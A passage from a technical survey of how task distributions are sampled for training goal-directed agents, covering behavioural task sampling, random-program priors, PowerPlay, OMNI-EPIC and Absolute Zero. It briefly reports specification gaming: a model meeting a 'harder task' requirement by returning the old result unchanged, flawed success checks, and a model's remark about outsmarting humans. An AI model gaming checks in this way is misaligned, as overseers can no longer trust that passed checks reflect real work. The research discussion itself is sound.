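The tests used the cheetah, the walker and a four-legged robot called the quadruped, with four tasks each, such as running backward, flipping and jumping. Bendib and colleagues tried several ways of learning the features and trained each with both samplers. The new sampler improved scores by 20% on average, doing better in 13 of their 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. The gains were largest for the cheetah and for two of the weaker ways of learning features. These were an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct states, and a method that approximates the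 probabilities of moving from one state to the next. With forward-backward features, the new sampler beat uniform sampling on all three robots. It also narrowed the differences between methods, mainly by raising the lowest scores.

A separate test compared four ways of drawing tasks. The figures after the ± signs show the spread between runs.

| How training tasks are drawn | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
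|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from the sphere | 464 ± 60 | 560 ± 42 | 634 ± 124 |
| From whole recordings | 482 ± 37 | 488 ± 11 | 421 ± 30 |
| From stretches of recordings | 512 ± 24 | 579 ± 25 | 678 ± 43 |
| From the fitted mixture | 579 ± 25 | 611 ± 23 | 704 ± 64 |

The fitted mixture beat the uniform draw by 25% for the cheetah, 9% for the walker and 11% for the quadruped. The quadruped result is the least certain of the three because its gain of 70 points is smaller than the spread between its uniform runs.

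Tasks from whole recordings did worse than uniform ones for the walker and much worse for the quadruped. Bendib and colleagues explain that a whole recording mixes many behaviours, and that a quadruped has trouble getting up after a fall, so failure dominates the totals. With the same recordings, the quadruped scored 421 or 704 points depending only on how the researchers cut them up and smoothed the result.

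The gap between the samplers widened as the number of dimensions grew from 50 to 1,000. With uniform sampling, scores often fell quickly beyond 100 dimensions, and for the cheetah and the walker they came close to failure at 750 and 1,000. With the fitted mixture, scores stayed fairly stable. When the two samplers were blended, scores for the cheetah and the walker fell as the share of uniform tasks rose, while the effect on the quadruped was less clear. A designer who adds uniform tasks for breadth should therefore expect lower scores on tests like these.

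### How far the gain carries over

The 20% gain is relative to purely uniform sampling, but some forward-backward models are trained differently. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes sampling half the task vectors uniformly and computing the other half by feeding recorded states through the model, so that each of these represents the goal of reaching a particular recorded state. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) still combines the same two sources. Behavioural task sampling may help less when half of the training tasks already come from the data.

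The advantage also depends on what the trained model is used for. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), the same three researchers look for a large collection of distinct behaviours, each good of its kind. For a walking robot, the search might sort behaviours into a grid by how much each foot touches the ground and keep the best one found for each cell. Here the standard forward-backward model had the highest average score, with the version that uses behavioural task sampling close behind. The researchers suggest that this search mainly needs a model that contains many distinct behaviours, whereas finding the right behaviour for a given reward also needs accurate estimates of value.

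An agent's score also depends on how it chooses its task vector *z* at test time. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* keeps the trained model and replaces only the regression that picks *z*, using a procedure that puts more emphasis on separating high-reward states from low-reward ones. In one maze, this raised the success rate with forward-backward features from 77.5% to 88.8%. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a model can contain a good behaviour that the usual inference step fails to find. Bendib and colleagues used the same regression for both samplers, so their comparison is fair in this respect, but better inference might recover some of the performance that uniform sampling seems to lose.

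### Who chose the tests and the recordings

People chose the test tasks in all these experiments. Bendib and colleagues say their sampler suits the way researchers usually design tests, because benchmark tasks reward behaviour that is plausible for the robot's body, such as walking or jumping. Recorded behaviour is plausible in the same way. A uniform draw mostly produces arbitrary blends of 50 features, which no benchmark includes, so an agent gets no credit for practising them.

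This is reasonable if the agent will serve people, who do want robots that walk, but it gives less guidance for an autotelic agent. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that success depends on how well the training prior covers the plausible tasks, and an agent that invents its own goals has no outside set of tasks to cover. A high score on a list of human tasks would show only that its practice prepared it for those tasks, not that it had a wide or interesting range of goals or that its designer had influenced them less.

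Like the data-based priors discussed earlier, behavioural task sampling depends on the choices of whoever collected the data. The recordings for the cheetah, the walker and the quadruped came from Random Network Distillation, an exploration method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours that are feasible but rare in the recordings may be underrepresented among the tasks. If the robot's recordings contain no throws, a task vector for throwing will almost never be sampled, although the mixture allows it.

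In the quality-diversity experiments, models trained on recordings of random exploration consistently beat models trained on expert demonstrations, even when the exploration covered only part of the space. Recordings from the quality-diversity search were worse training data than recordings from Random Network Distillation, because the search refined behaviours it had already found instead of finding new ones.

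Rewards in all these experiments depend only on the current state, so the experiments do not cover goals like landing the ball twice. Bendib and colleagues also require rewards to be weighted sums of the learned features. Measuring how much the distribution matters for goals that are programs requires experiments with a sampler that generates code.

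## Experiments that draw tasks from a universal programming language

Sampling goal programs at random is easy, but it favors short programs. Suppose the robot's goal language has nine instructions and an end marker, and the sampler picks among these ten symbols with equal probability until it picks the end marker. A sampled program has at most *k* instructions with probability 1 − 0.9^(*k*+1), so 52% of samples have six or fewer. The probability of sampling a particular 50-instruction program is 10⁻⁵¹, because the sampler must pick 50 particular symbols and then the end marker.

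About one in 200 programs drawn has at least 50 instructions, so a robot that draws one goal per second gets more than 400 of them a day. But there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ programs with exactly 50 instructions, so it has practically no chance of drawing a particular one that a person had in mind. In ten years the robot can expect to draw each seven-instruction program about three times, while a given eight-instruction program has only a 27% chance of coming up.

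### Random programs as an intelligence test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, drew tasks in this way from a real language. They wanted a practical version of the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ:

AIQ(π) ≈ (1/*N*) · Σᵢ *V*(*p*ᵢ, π)

Here *p*₁ to *p*_N are random programs and *V*(*p*ᵢ, π) is the reward that agent π collects in one trial with program *p*ᵢ. Unlike the original measure, the formula needs no weights for simplicity, because short programs are already sampled more often.

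Legg and Veness had to make several choices to turn the definition into a working test. Their language is BF, which has only eight symbols. These move a pointer along a tape of cells, change a cell's value by 1, read, write, and start and end a loop. In each cycle the agent acts and the program runs. The first symbol the program writes is the reward and the next is the agent's observation, so one program defines both the world and the goal.

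| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| BF as the reference machine | It is easy to sample from, and a simple machine is much easier to build than a realistic one |
| A limit of 1,000 steps per cycle | No procedure can spot every program that runs forever, and one that runs too long is just as useless in practice |
| Ending the cycle when a program tries to write extra output | More programs finish in time |
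| An added instruction that writes a random symbol | Environments should not always be deterministic |
| A history of the agent's actions on the input tape | Programs that read many symbols have something to read, and can more easily compute functions of past actions |
| Removing pointless code, such as adding 1 and then subtracting it | Programs get shorter and faster, and the commonest kind of pointless infinite loop disappears |
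| Discarding programs that lack a read or a write instruction | Without reading, a program ignores the agent's actions, and without writing it gives no reward |
| A first bit that decides whether to flip the sign of the rewards | An agent that acts at random scores zero on average |

About 90% of programs stayed within the step limit and produced output in every cycle.

The filters favour longer programs. With the random instruction and an end marker, this version of BF has ten symbols, like the toy language. In the toy language, only a third of random programs contain both of two given instructions, such as read and write, and short programs rarely do, so discarding programs that lack either one removes short programs more often than long ones. In the toy language 69% of programs have ten instructions or fewer, but among 200,000 programs that passed the filters of Legg and Veness, just under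 40% were that short. Legg and Veness also looked through the sampled environments. Programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, and many of those with about 30 symbols seemed "quite incomprehensible".

They tested six agents, using 10,000 programs per test for all but the slowest one. After 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked as one would expect, from lowest to highest:

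1. Random, which scored zero.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0).
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of the ideal agent AIXI.

With fewer cycles, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly.

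Legg and Veness got qualitatively the same results when they changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, or raised the step limit. This is some evidence that the choice of reference machine hardly matters, but every variant was still BF. They acknowledge that one machine is only one data point, but are somewhat encouraged that it was the first and only one they tried.

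They also expected the choice of machine to affect which tasks were more probable. A machine like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would make environments that lists describe compactly more probable, so designers would raise their agents' scores fastest by making them good at such environments. A machine like Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would do the same for environments with a rule structure. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would bring the test closer to the real world. On this account, the choice of language affects which abilities the test rewards, even though all these languages can express the same environments.

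### How rarely a random program is interesting

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, measured how often random programs in a universal language produce tasks worth sampling. In each task, the program writes a sequence and a neural network predicts each next symbol. They used a variant of BF with seven instructions and ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. All but about one program in 5,000 produced regular output, such as a short repeated pattern.

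They then filtered out the "boring" sequences and fitted a simple statistical model to the remaining programs. The model picks each instruction with a probability that depends on the previous two. Under this model, the write instruction comes up 27% of the time instead of 14%, and pairs that cancel each other, such as a step left followed by a step right, almost never occur. The share of interesting sequences rose from 0.02% to 2.5%, a 137-fold increase.

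The new sampler is still universal. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a sampler stays universal if it is computable, gives every possible beginning of a program a probability above zero, and makes these probabilities shrink to zero as the beginnings get longer. Their proof also constructs another universal machine on which uniform sampling gives exactly the same distribution of outputs, so tuning the sampler is equivalent to changing the reference machine.

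This is a mild case of an *interestingness filter*, a step that keeps or discards proposed tasks according to whether they seem worth pursuing. Here people made that judgement, which shaped the sampler without making any program impossible to sample. The 137-fold gain measures how often the sampler produces sequences that pass the filter. It does not measure learning, because the networks had not yet been retrained on the new sequences.

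### Whether random programs teach anything useful

Grau-Moya and colleagues took networks trained on the outputs of uniformly drawn programs, most of them dull, and tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were slightly more accurate than random guessing. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that universal machines do not necessarily give human tasks a high probability, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote.

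In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced programs with neural networks that have random weights. These networks turn random characters into partly predictable strings. A model trained only on these strings predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger versions of the model did better. On some of the datasets, it beat a standard statistical model that predicts each character from the few before it. Pre-training on the strings also sped up later training on real data.

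The no-free-lunch theorems rule out any advantage on average over all possible tasks, but Bloem argues that they don't apply if we assume that a computation fed with randomness produced the data. Almost any data that people might want to analyse would satisfy this assumption. It explains why training on random computations can help at all, but not how much it helps with any particular task.

Random programs seem to work best when every program requires the same skill. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute code step by step, using random, meaningless programs in MicroPy, a simplified but Turing-complete language. The transformer then correctly ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. A loop works the same way in a meaningless program as in a useful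 one, so the choice of programs probably matters less here than it would for an agent that has to learn a new skill for each goal.

Random generation has needed more reward design and screening for tasks that involve acting. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) generated games from random neural networks, which are not a universal language, and used them to train a learning rule, a network that determines how other agents learn. Half of each game's reward depends on whether the agent agrees with a random strategy at each step, which gives it constant feedback. A game passed screening only if a standard learning algorithm clearly beat simple habits, such as always pressing the same button. Gaspard chose 16 of the first 48 games that passed.

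The trained rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, six of which people had designed. It did worse than DQN, a standard hand-written learning algorithm, on most of them, including all six human-designed games. Gaspard suggests that the gap could come from too little training, too narrow a range of games, or both. The experiment did not compare screened games with unscreened ones, so it doesn't show how much the screening contributed.

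### PowerPlay

All these samplers draw tasks with probabilities that stay fixed during training. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay instead chooses each new task according to what the system can already do. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) justifies letting the system choose its own tasks on the grounds that human teachers generally don't know which ones it cannot yet solve.

PowerPlay starts with a *solver*, a program or neural network that can do some set of tasks, and searches for a pair consisting of a new task and a modified solver. It accepts a pair that meets three conditions:

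1. The old solver cannot do the new task.
2. The modified solver can do it.
3. The modified solver can still do every earlier task.

It then stores the pair and searches for the next one. Suppose the robot has learned to reach spots 1, 2 and 3. "Be at spot 4" counts as a new task if the current solver fails at it. If the robot has learned a general way of walking to any numbered spot, "be at spot 4" fails the first condition, and the search has to find another task. A task can also be to do an old task with less time or memory, which lets the system improve skills it already has.

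The order of the search determines which of the many acceptable pairs is chosen. Each candidate program *p* proposes a task, modifies the solver and checks the three conditions. It has a probability *P*(*p*), which might halve with each extra bit of length. The search sets a time limit *T* and runs each program for up to *P*(*p*) · *T* steps. If no program succeeds, the search doubles *T* and starts again.

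Suppose program A has a probability of 1/1,024 and needs 100 steps, while program B has a probability of 1/16 and needs 3,000 steps. A succeeds only when *T* is at least 102,400, and B only when *T* is at least 48,000. If the limit starts at 1 and doubles, B succeeds when *T* reaches 65,536, while A would not succeed until *T* reached 131,072. B succeeds first even though it takes 30 times as many steps, because it is 64 times as probable. If the programs came from the toy language, a given 50-instruction program would get its first step only when *T* reached 10⁵¹.

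The steps include those spent checking earlier tasks, so the search favours new skills that don't affect old ones. If the system records which parts of the solver each task uses, it has to retest only the tasks that depend on the parts it changed.

After each success, PowerPlay can raise the probability of the successful program, or of all successful programs so far. Schmidhuber says this is justified to the extent that future successful programs resemble past ones. New programs can also read, copy and edit stored ones, so a long program can become easy to find if most of it already exists.

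PowerPlay could in principle keep adding trivial tasks forever by giving each one its own unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber expects this to stop at the latest when storage runs out, because the system must then use the same code for several tasks. He also concedes that the method is greedy. It always takes the easiest available task, so a long series of easy tasks could delay a hard one that would have taught the system more.

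### The first PowerPlay experiments

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, tried the method on two small problems. In one, the solver was a neural network that labels points in a square as 0 or 1. A new task was to flip the label of a point without changing the labels the network had already learned. About half the search time went into making the network's weights smaller, which counts as simplifying it. At first a straight line separated the two labels, but the boundary became increasingly curved as tasks accumulated.

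In the other experiment, a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory, moved a window over a photograph of Lugano. The window was 81 pixels wide and, like human vision, sharper in the middle than at the edges. To pose a new task, the system generated a set of input numbers on which the current network failed to stop in time. It then changed a few weights at random until the network did stop, and stored the network's final internal state as the goal to reproduce on those inputs.

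In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system completed 340 tasks of its own. Of these, 67 were new sequences of eye movements, up to 27 steps long, and the other 273 made the network simpler or more efficient. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task. The search tried changing one to fifteen weights at a time, but successful changes altered only 2.9 on average, as expected if changing many weights tends to break old skills.

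The experiment shows that the search can add skills for at least eight hours without losing old ones. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether the skills helped with tasks that people set, and left this for future work. They also say that people may find the changes in the network's weights hard to interpret.

PowerPlay's user still defines a great deal, as the experiment with the photograph shows.

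| What the user defines | In the experiment with the photograph |
|---|---|
| The set of possible solvers | All weight settings of one network with 1,120 connections |
| The set of possible tasks | Stop in a particular internal state when given particular inputs, or simplify the network |
| The starting solver | An initial setting of the weights |
| The search order | Shorter task codes first and with more time, and half the time on simplification |

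Schmidhuber says that PowerPlay's behaviour depends on the search algorithm and on the sets of solvers, tasks and candidate programs. A user can also influence it by inserting a few tasks of her own, because the code that solves them makes some later inventions easier to find than others. A designer could therefore steer the system for years without forbidding any task.

### Learning which programs to draw

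Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, combined random programs with an adaptive search. They trained two transformers together from random weights. A *generator* writes programs in a language like BF, and a *learner* predicts the programs' output bytes. The generator gets a reward for programs that help the learner progress.

They first considered rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by mixing random bytes into its output, and the learner gains nothing from them. Their final reward compares the direction in which the new program's output would change the learner's weights with the direction in which training has actually changed them since its halfway point. Output that the learner already predicts well earns little because it would cause almost no change. Random bytes also earn little, because they push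 the weights in directions that rarely match the learner's progress.

For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues trained other learners on programs from a fixed universal prior, which draws instructions independently until it draws an end marker, as in the toy language. Both samplers can produce every program and differ only in how probable they make each one. The learners then had to predict text, images, speech, music and computer code that they had never trained on. As computing power increased, predictions improved steadily with the adaptive generator and much more slowly with the fixed prior.

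The difference also showed in tasks where the learner must work out a rule, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input. The learner trained with the adaptive generator reached almost 100% on three of the six tasks, while the one trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of this ability.

Cowsik and colleagues also searched the programs for familiar number sequences. In 164 million programs from the fixed prior, they found arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no geometric, quadratic, cubic or Fibonacci sequences. The generator had produced all of these by round 512 of training. One of its Fibonacci programs has ten instructions followed by an end marker. The language has 19 symbols including the end marker, so the fixed prior would draw that program about once in 19¹¹ attempts (roughly 120 trillion).

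This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the prior over programs, and the effect was large. However, the learner's goal is always to predict the next byte, and the generator changes only the data to be predicted, so the result may not carry over to a robot that has to learn a different behaviour for each goal. The models were also small, with fewer than 25 million adjustable weights.

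A learner trained on sequences from hand-designed grammars predicted text and code better than one trained on the adaptive generator's sequences, but it was much worse on images, music, audio and speech. As in the maze experiments of Frans and colleagues, training on tasks that resembled the tests gave better results on those tests than training on a broader range of tasks.

Cowsik and colleagues designed the rule by which the sampler turns experience into new probabilities. They chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and they penalised the generator for moving far from the uniform prior. They also added ten ready-made instructions to the eight basic ones, which makes some programs shorter and therefore more probable at the start. They set the strength of the penalty, the learning rates and the batch size by searching for the values that gave the best predictions on web text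 and DNA. Human data therefore influenced how the generator learned, although neither network trained on it.

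## Systems in which a language model writes tasks as code

Randomly drawn programs rarely make useful tasks, even in BF, where most of them run. In a language such as Python, random text almost never runs.

Like the random samplers, a language model writes a program one piece at a time, but the probability of each piece depends on everything before it and is learned from text and code that people wrote. Any particular long program is still improbable. If the model gave each piece of a 1,000-piece program a probability of 0.9, that exact program would come up about once in 10⁴⁶ draws. But many of the other programs it writes also work, and they concern things a person would recognise, such as sorting a list or kicking a ball. The goal space is the same as before, but sampling now favours programs like those people write rather than short ones.

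### Darwin-complete encodings

Researchers wanted an unrestricted task language before they had a practical way to sample from one. In *AI-GAs*, Clune starts from an earlier system, POET, which trains simulated robots on obstacle courses it generates. A few numbers, such as gap width and tree stump height, describe each course. POET can keep generating new courses, but no setting of those numbers produces a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess.

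Clune modelled the term "Darwin-complete" on "Turing-complete". A learning environment includes the world as well as the reward, so a Darwin-complete encoding must cover more than a universal goal space does. In the robot's room, a goal program can score anything the robot does with the ball and the bin. A Darwin-complete encoding could also add a staircase or replace the room with a chessboard.

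Clune's own candidate was a neural network that generates the environment. In an early test, such a network generated images to train a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits, but the second network learned to recognise real digits four times faster from them than from real examples. Clune warned that an encoding this expressive might be impossible to search, and suggested confining it to a simulator with our laws of physics. That would shrink the search and produce skills that are more relevant to our world and easier for us to understand.

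Even with a smaller search space, the system still has to choose tasks. Rewarding the generator for tasks on which the robot improves isn't enough, because, as Faldor and colleagues point out, a robot can learn countless tasks that differ only trivially, such as kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. They add that formulas for interestingness have failed once a search started to optimise them. They instead ask a language model which tasks are interesting, as an earlier system called OMNI did, on the theory that the model has learned human judgements of interestingness from its training text. OMNI chose tasks within a narrow, ready-made set of worlds, while its successor, OMNI-EPIC, has the language model write the worlds and rewards too.

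### How OMNI-EPIC produces a task

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks, each with an English description, a Python program and a record of whether a robot learned it. The researchers wrote the first three tasks: cross a coloured bridge with gaps, climb a flight of stairs, and kick a ball into a goal. The system then repeats six steps.

1. **Retrieval.** It picks a task from the archive at random and looks up the most similar ones, five that a robot learned and five that a robot failed to learn. To compare tasks, it uses a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
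2. **Description.** Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reads these tasks and describes a new one in English.
3. **Code.** The same model translates the description into a program for PyBullet, a physics simulator. The program builds the world, moves any moving parts, computes the reward and decides when an attempt ends. It also contains a separate function that checks for success. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
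4. **Interestingness filter.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and answers yes or no to whether it is interesting. A "no" discards the task.
5. **Training.** A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a robot on the task for two million steps, starting from the policy that an earlier robot learned on the most similar solved task.
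6. **Success check.** If the success function returns true, the task enters the archive as learned. If not, GPT-4o revises the program once, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and training resumes. A task that fails again enters the archive as failed.

The reward guides training, and a separate success function checks whether the robot has completed the task. For "run forward", the reward can include bonuses for speed and running-like leg movements, while the success function only checks whether the robot has passed a certain point. The robot never trains on the success function, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it.

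Generated success functions can still contain mistakes. In one task the robot has to push a domino and start a chain reaction, but the success function returns true as soon as any one of the ten dominoes is falling. This is the same kind of error as counting a bounce inside the bin as a second landing. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robots' attempts, and the viewers' judgments matched the success function's result 72.7% of the time.

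### What the OMNI-EPIC experiments found

To see a long sequence of tasks without spending compute on training, Faldor and colleagues ran 200 rounds in which they assumed that the robot succeeded at every task. The tasks branched out from kicking balls and crossing bridges to delivering objects, searching a building and clearing a construction site. They stress that moving platforms, buttons and levers appeared although none of the three starting tasks had them. However, the prompt for new tasks also included worked examples of environment code. The examples they print include a boat that moves when the robot presses a button and a door that opens when the robot touches a lever.

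They also did five shorter runs in which they actually trained robots. In the one they describe most fully, robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the filter rejected one. These results changed the tasks the system proposed next. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks no longer involved pushing anything. After another failed on an obstacle course, the system proposed a course with fewer obstacles. Robots that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for robots that learned each task from scratch.

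Removing parts of the system reduced the number of tasks learned.

| Change to the system | Tasks learned in one run |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| The prompt shows random archive tasks instead of similar ones | 5 |
| The prompt shows no failed tasks | 7 |
| The prompt does not ask for learnable tasks | 0 |

Each row describes a single run, so the difference between five and seven means little. The last row also involves more than one change, because the altered prompt included a request for rich environments with many objects and the original did not. Still, a language model can evidently propose tasks far beyond what the robot can learn when interestingness is its only goal.

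Faldor and colleagues measured variety by placing every task on a two-dimensional map, using the same kind of text comparison as in the retrieval step, and counting how many cells of a 50-by-50 grid contained a task. The full system filled more cells than either a version without the archive or a version with no notion of interestingness, and they report the difference as statistically significant at the 5% level. But each version ran only three times, and if each run counts as one observation, the exact form of their test can't give a p-value below 5%. The ranking is therefore more convincing than the significance level. The map also measures differences in the tasks' text, which may not match differences in the skills they require.

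A second measure counts new tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that a robot eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting. Over five runs with training, the full system again scored higher than both reduced versions, and its count rose steadily until the runs ended. Every task the full system's robots learned also passed the interestingness test, but this is weak evidence of quality because a language model had already filtered the tasks by much the same criterion.

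### What the designers of OMNI-EPIC fixed

Faldor and colleagues say the system can, in principle, create "any simulatable learning task", but that the current version is not yet Darwin-complete, mainly because it writes code for a single simulator. They think letting it install, modify or write simulators would remove this limit.

The robot and the prompt's rules for tasks are fixed, as the simulator is. In the main experiments, the robot is always a model of R2-D2, the droid from Star Wars, with six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn either way and jump. The prompt lists grabbing, picking up, carrying and stacking objects as things the robot cannot do, and forbids tasks that need these skills. It also forbids mazes, asks for tasks that don't take too long, and requires them to "align with human values and ethics". A task counts as interesting if it is new, creative, surprising,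 fun to watch, suitably difficult or useful to people.

Forbidding a kind of task in the prompt does not make it impossible to generate, as a restriction in the programming language would. The construction-site task from the long run tells the robot to pick up bricks, metal and planks one piece at a time, although the prompt rules this out. The task's code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when it touches the right bin. The instruction probably only made such tasks rarer.

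The support, meaning the set of tasks the generator could propose next, may be small at any one moment. Faldor and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0, so the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. The main source of randomness is then which archive task the retrieval step picks. With 100 tasks in the archive, there are roughly 100 possible prompts and so roughly 100 possible next tasks, though Python could express infinitely many. The prompts change only when a task passes the filter and joins the archive. Faldor and colleagues concede that the generator could get stuck in a cycle of rejected proposals, but consider this unlikely.

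They also argue that the starting tasks have little influence, because five runs with the same three tasks produced quite different environments. This shows that chance matters, but they would have had to change the starting tasks to find out whether those matter too.

Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that the generated environments resemble ones in the language model's training data. They searched online for copies and found none, and they argue that familiar environments would be useful anyway.

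| OMNI-EPIC | Content | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| What the language can express | Any world, reward and success check that Python can build in PyBullet for the chosen robot | The makers of PyBullet, and the researchers who chose it and the robot |
| What the filters remove | Code that keeps crashing, and tasks that GPT-4o finds uninteresting | The researchers, who wrote the criteria, and OpenAI, which trained the model |
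| What the sampler favours | Tasks like those in the prompt, at a difficulty the robot can probably manage | Anthropic, which trained the model, and the researchers, who wrote the prompt, the examples and the starting tasks; later also the robot's record |

### Tasks made of a program, an input and an output

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no simulated world. A single language model both proposes and solves puzzles about Python programs, and it trains on its results in both roles. The name refers to the absence of human-written training problems, though the model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code.

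Each task consists of a program *p*, an input *i* and the output *o* = *p*(*i*). The solver is given two of these and has to supply the third. For example, if *p* adds up the odd numbers in a list, the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 4.

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input [1, 2, 3], predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 4, find an input that produces it. The checker runs the program on the answer, so [3, 1] is as good as [1, 2, 3].
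- **Induction:** given several inputs with their outputs and a short hint, write the program. The solver sees half of the examples, and its program has to work on the hidden half too.

Abduction tasks can cover any condition that a quick computation can check. One writes a program that returns True when its input meets the condition, then asks the model for such an input. Zhao and colleagues gave their trained model a number puzzle in this way. One could even use the two-landings program from the robot's room and ask for a record of movements that scores 1. The model would write such a record without throwing a ball, because it can act only by writing text.

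The archive for this system starts with one program that returns its input unchanged. The model reads six earlier tasks, with instructions to produce something different, and proposes a program with an input. It accepts the new task only after three checks:

1. The program has to run without errors and return something.
2. It must not use any module on a list of 15 forbidden names. These include modules for random numbers, dates and running other programs, and also hashlib, a library of functions that are designed to be hard to run backwards.
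3. Two runs on the same input have to give the same output.

A program that returned the result of a coin toss would pass the third check half of the time, so the ban on random numbers also helps exclude such programs. Zhao and colleagues excluded random programs because their answers are difficult to verify, but say that future versions should include them. These rules run as code, unlike OMNI-EPIC's instruction against picking things up, so a program that uses a forbidden module never becomes a task.

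### The reward for proposing difficult tasks

The solver attempts each proposed task eight times. If *s* is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

reward = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

A task that the solver always or never gets right earns nothing. One correct attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and seven earn 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, and the average reward shows what "moderate" means here. If the solver gets a task right with probability *q* on each attempt, then:

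average reward = (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸

The first term is the average of 1 − *s*, and the second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. The formula reaches its maximum of about 0.65 at *q* ≈ 0.26, so the proposer gets the highest average reward from puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, a puzzle that used to be ideal becomes too easy, and the proposer has to find harder ones.

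A Llama model that Zhao and colleagues trained this way once wrote, while planning a puzzle, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The prompt had asked for challenging puzzles for an IQ test, so this may just be an exaggerated version of the request. Zhao and colleagues call the output concerning and say that such systems still need oversight.

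### What Absolute Zero achieved

The training raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with seven billion adjustable weights, from 40.2 to 50.4 on a set of code and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. On code alone the margin was only 0.3 points, and on mathematics alone several models trained on human mathematics problems did better, the best by 6.7 points. The result is still striking because Absolute Zero's own tasks include no mathematics problems like those in the tests. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points with three billion weights to 13.2 points with 14 billion.

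The ordinary seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 started at 39.8 and reached 46.8 with the full method. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, it reached 45.4. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from puzzles that the model could already write, without training as a proposer, when given a suitable prompt and some earlier examples. Removing the examples lowered the score to 43.8, and using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3.

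Zhao and colleagues also tried starting the archive with programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job interview questions. The model did better on code at first but ended up at about the same level as without them, and it did worse on mathematics. In another variant, they asked the model to build new programs out of old ones, to make the tasks steadily harder. The new program often returned the old one's result unchanged, which met the requirement without adding any difficulty.

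| Absolute Zero | Content | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| What the language can express | Any condition on a written answer that a deterministic Python program can check within the time allowed | The makers of Python, and the researchers who chose it and the three task types |
| What the filters remove | Programs that crash, return nothing, use forbidden modules or give varying outputs | The researchers |
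| What the sampler favours | Programs like those in the model's training text, then increasingly ones that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time | Alibaba, which trained the model, the researchers, who wrote the prompt and the reward, and the solver's own results |

### Tasks as formal specifications

In Absolute Zero, running the proposed program determines the right answer. Most programming tasks have no such reference program, so solutions are usually checked against test cases, which a wrong program can pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the test cases with proofs.

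Each task is a *formal specification*, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust along with a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. Verus doesn't accept incorrect programs but sometimes rejects correct ones, so the solver trains only on accepted solutions.

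The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification requires a list in ascending order but doesn't require the list to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list is correct. A perfect checker therefore prevents cheating on a task, but the specification can still fail to describe the intended task.

In the main experiment, the system starts with 274 specifications that earlier researchers had translated from another verification language. A three-billion-parameter model attempts each one ten times. The system labels a problem easy if at least 80% of the attempts succeed, medium if 20% up to 80% do, hard if some but fewer than 20% do, and impossible if none do. It then shows the model 12 labeled problems, three of each difficulty, and asks for new problems of a stated difficulty, in equal numbers across the four labels. It discards duplicates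 and badly formed specifications, adds the rest to the collection, retrains the solver and repeats.

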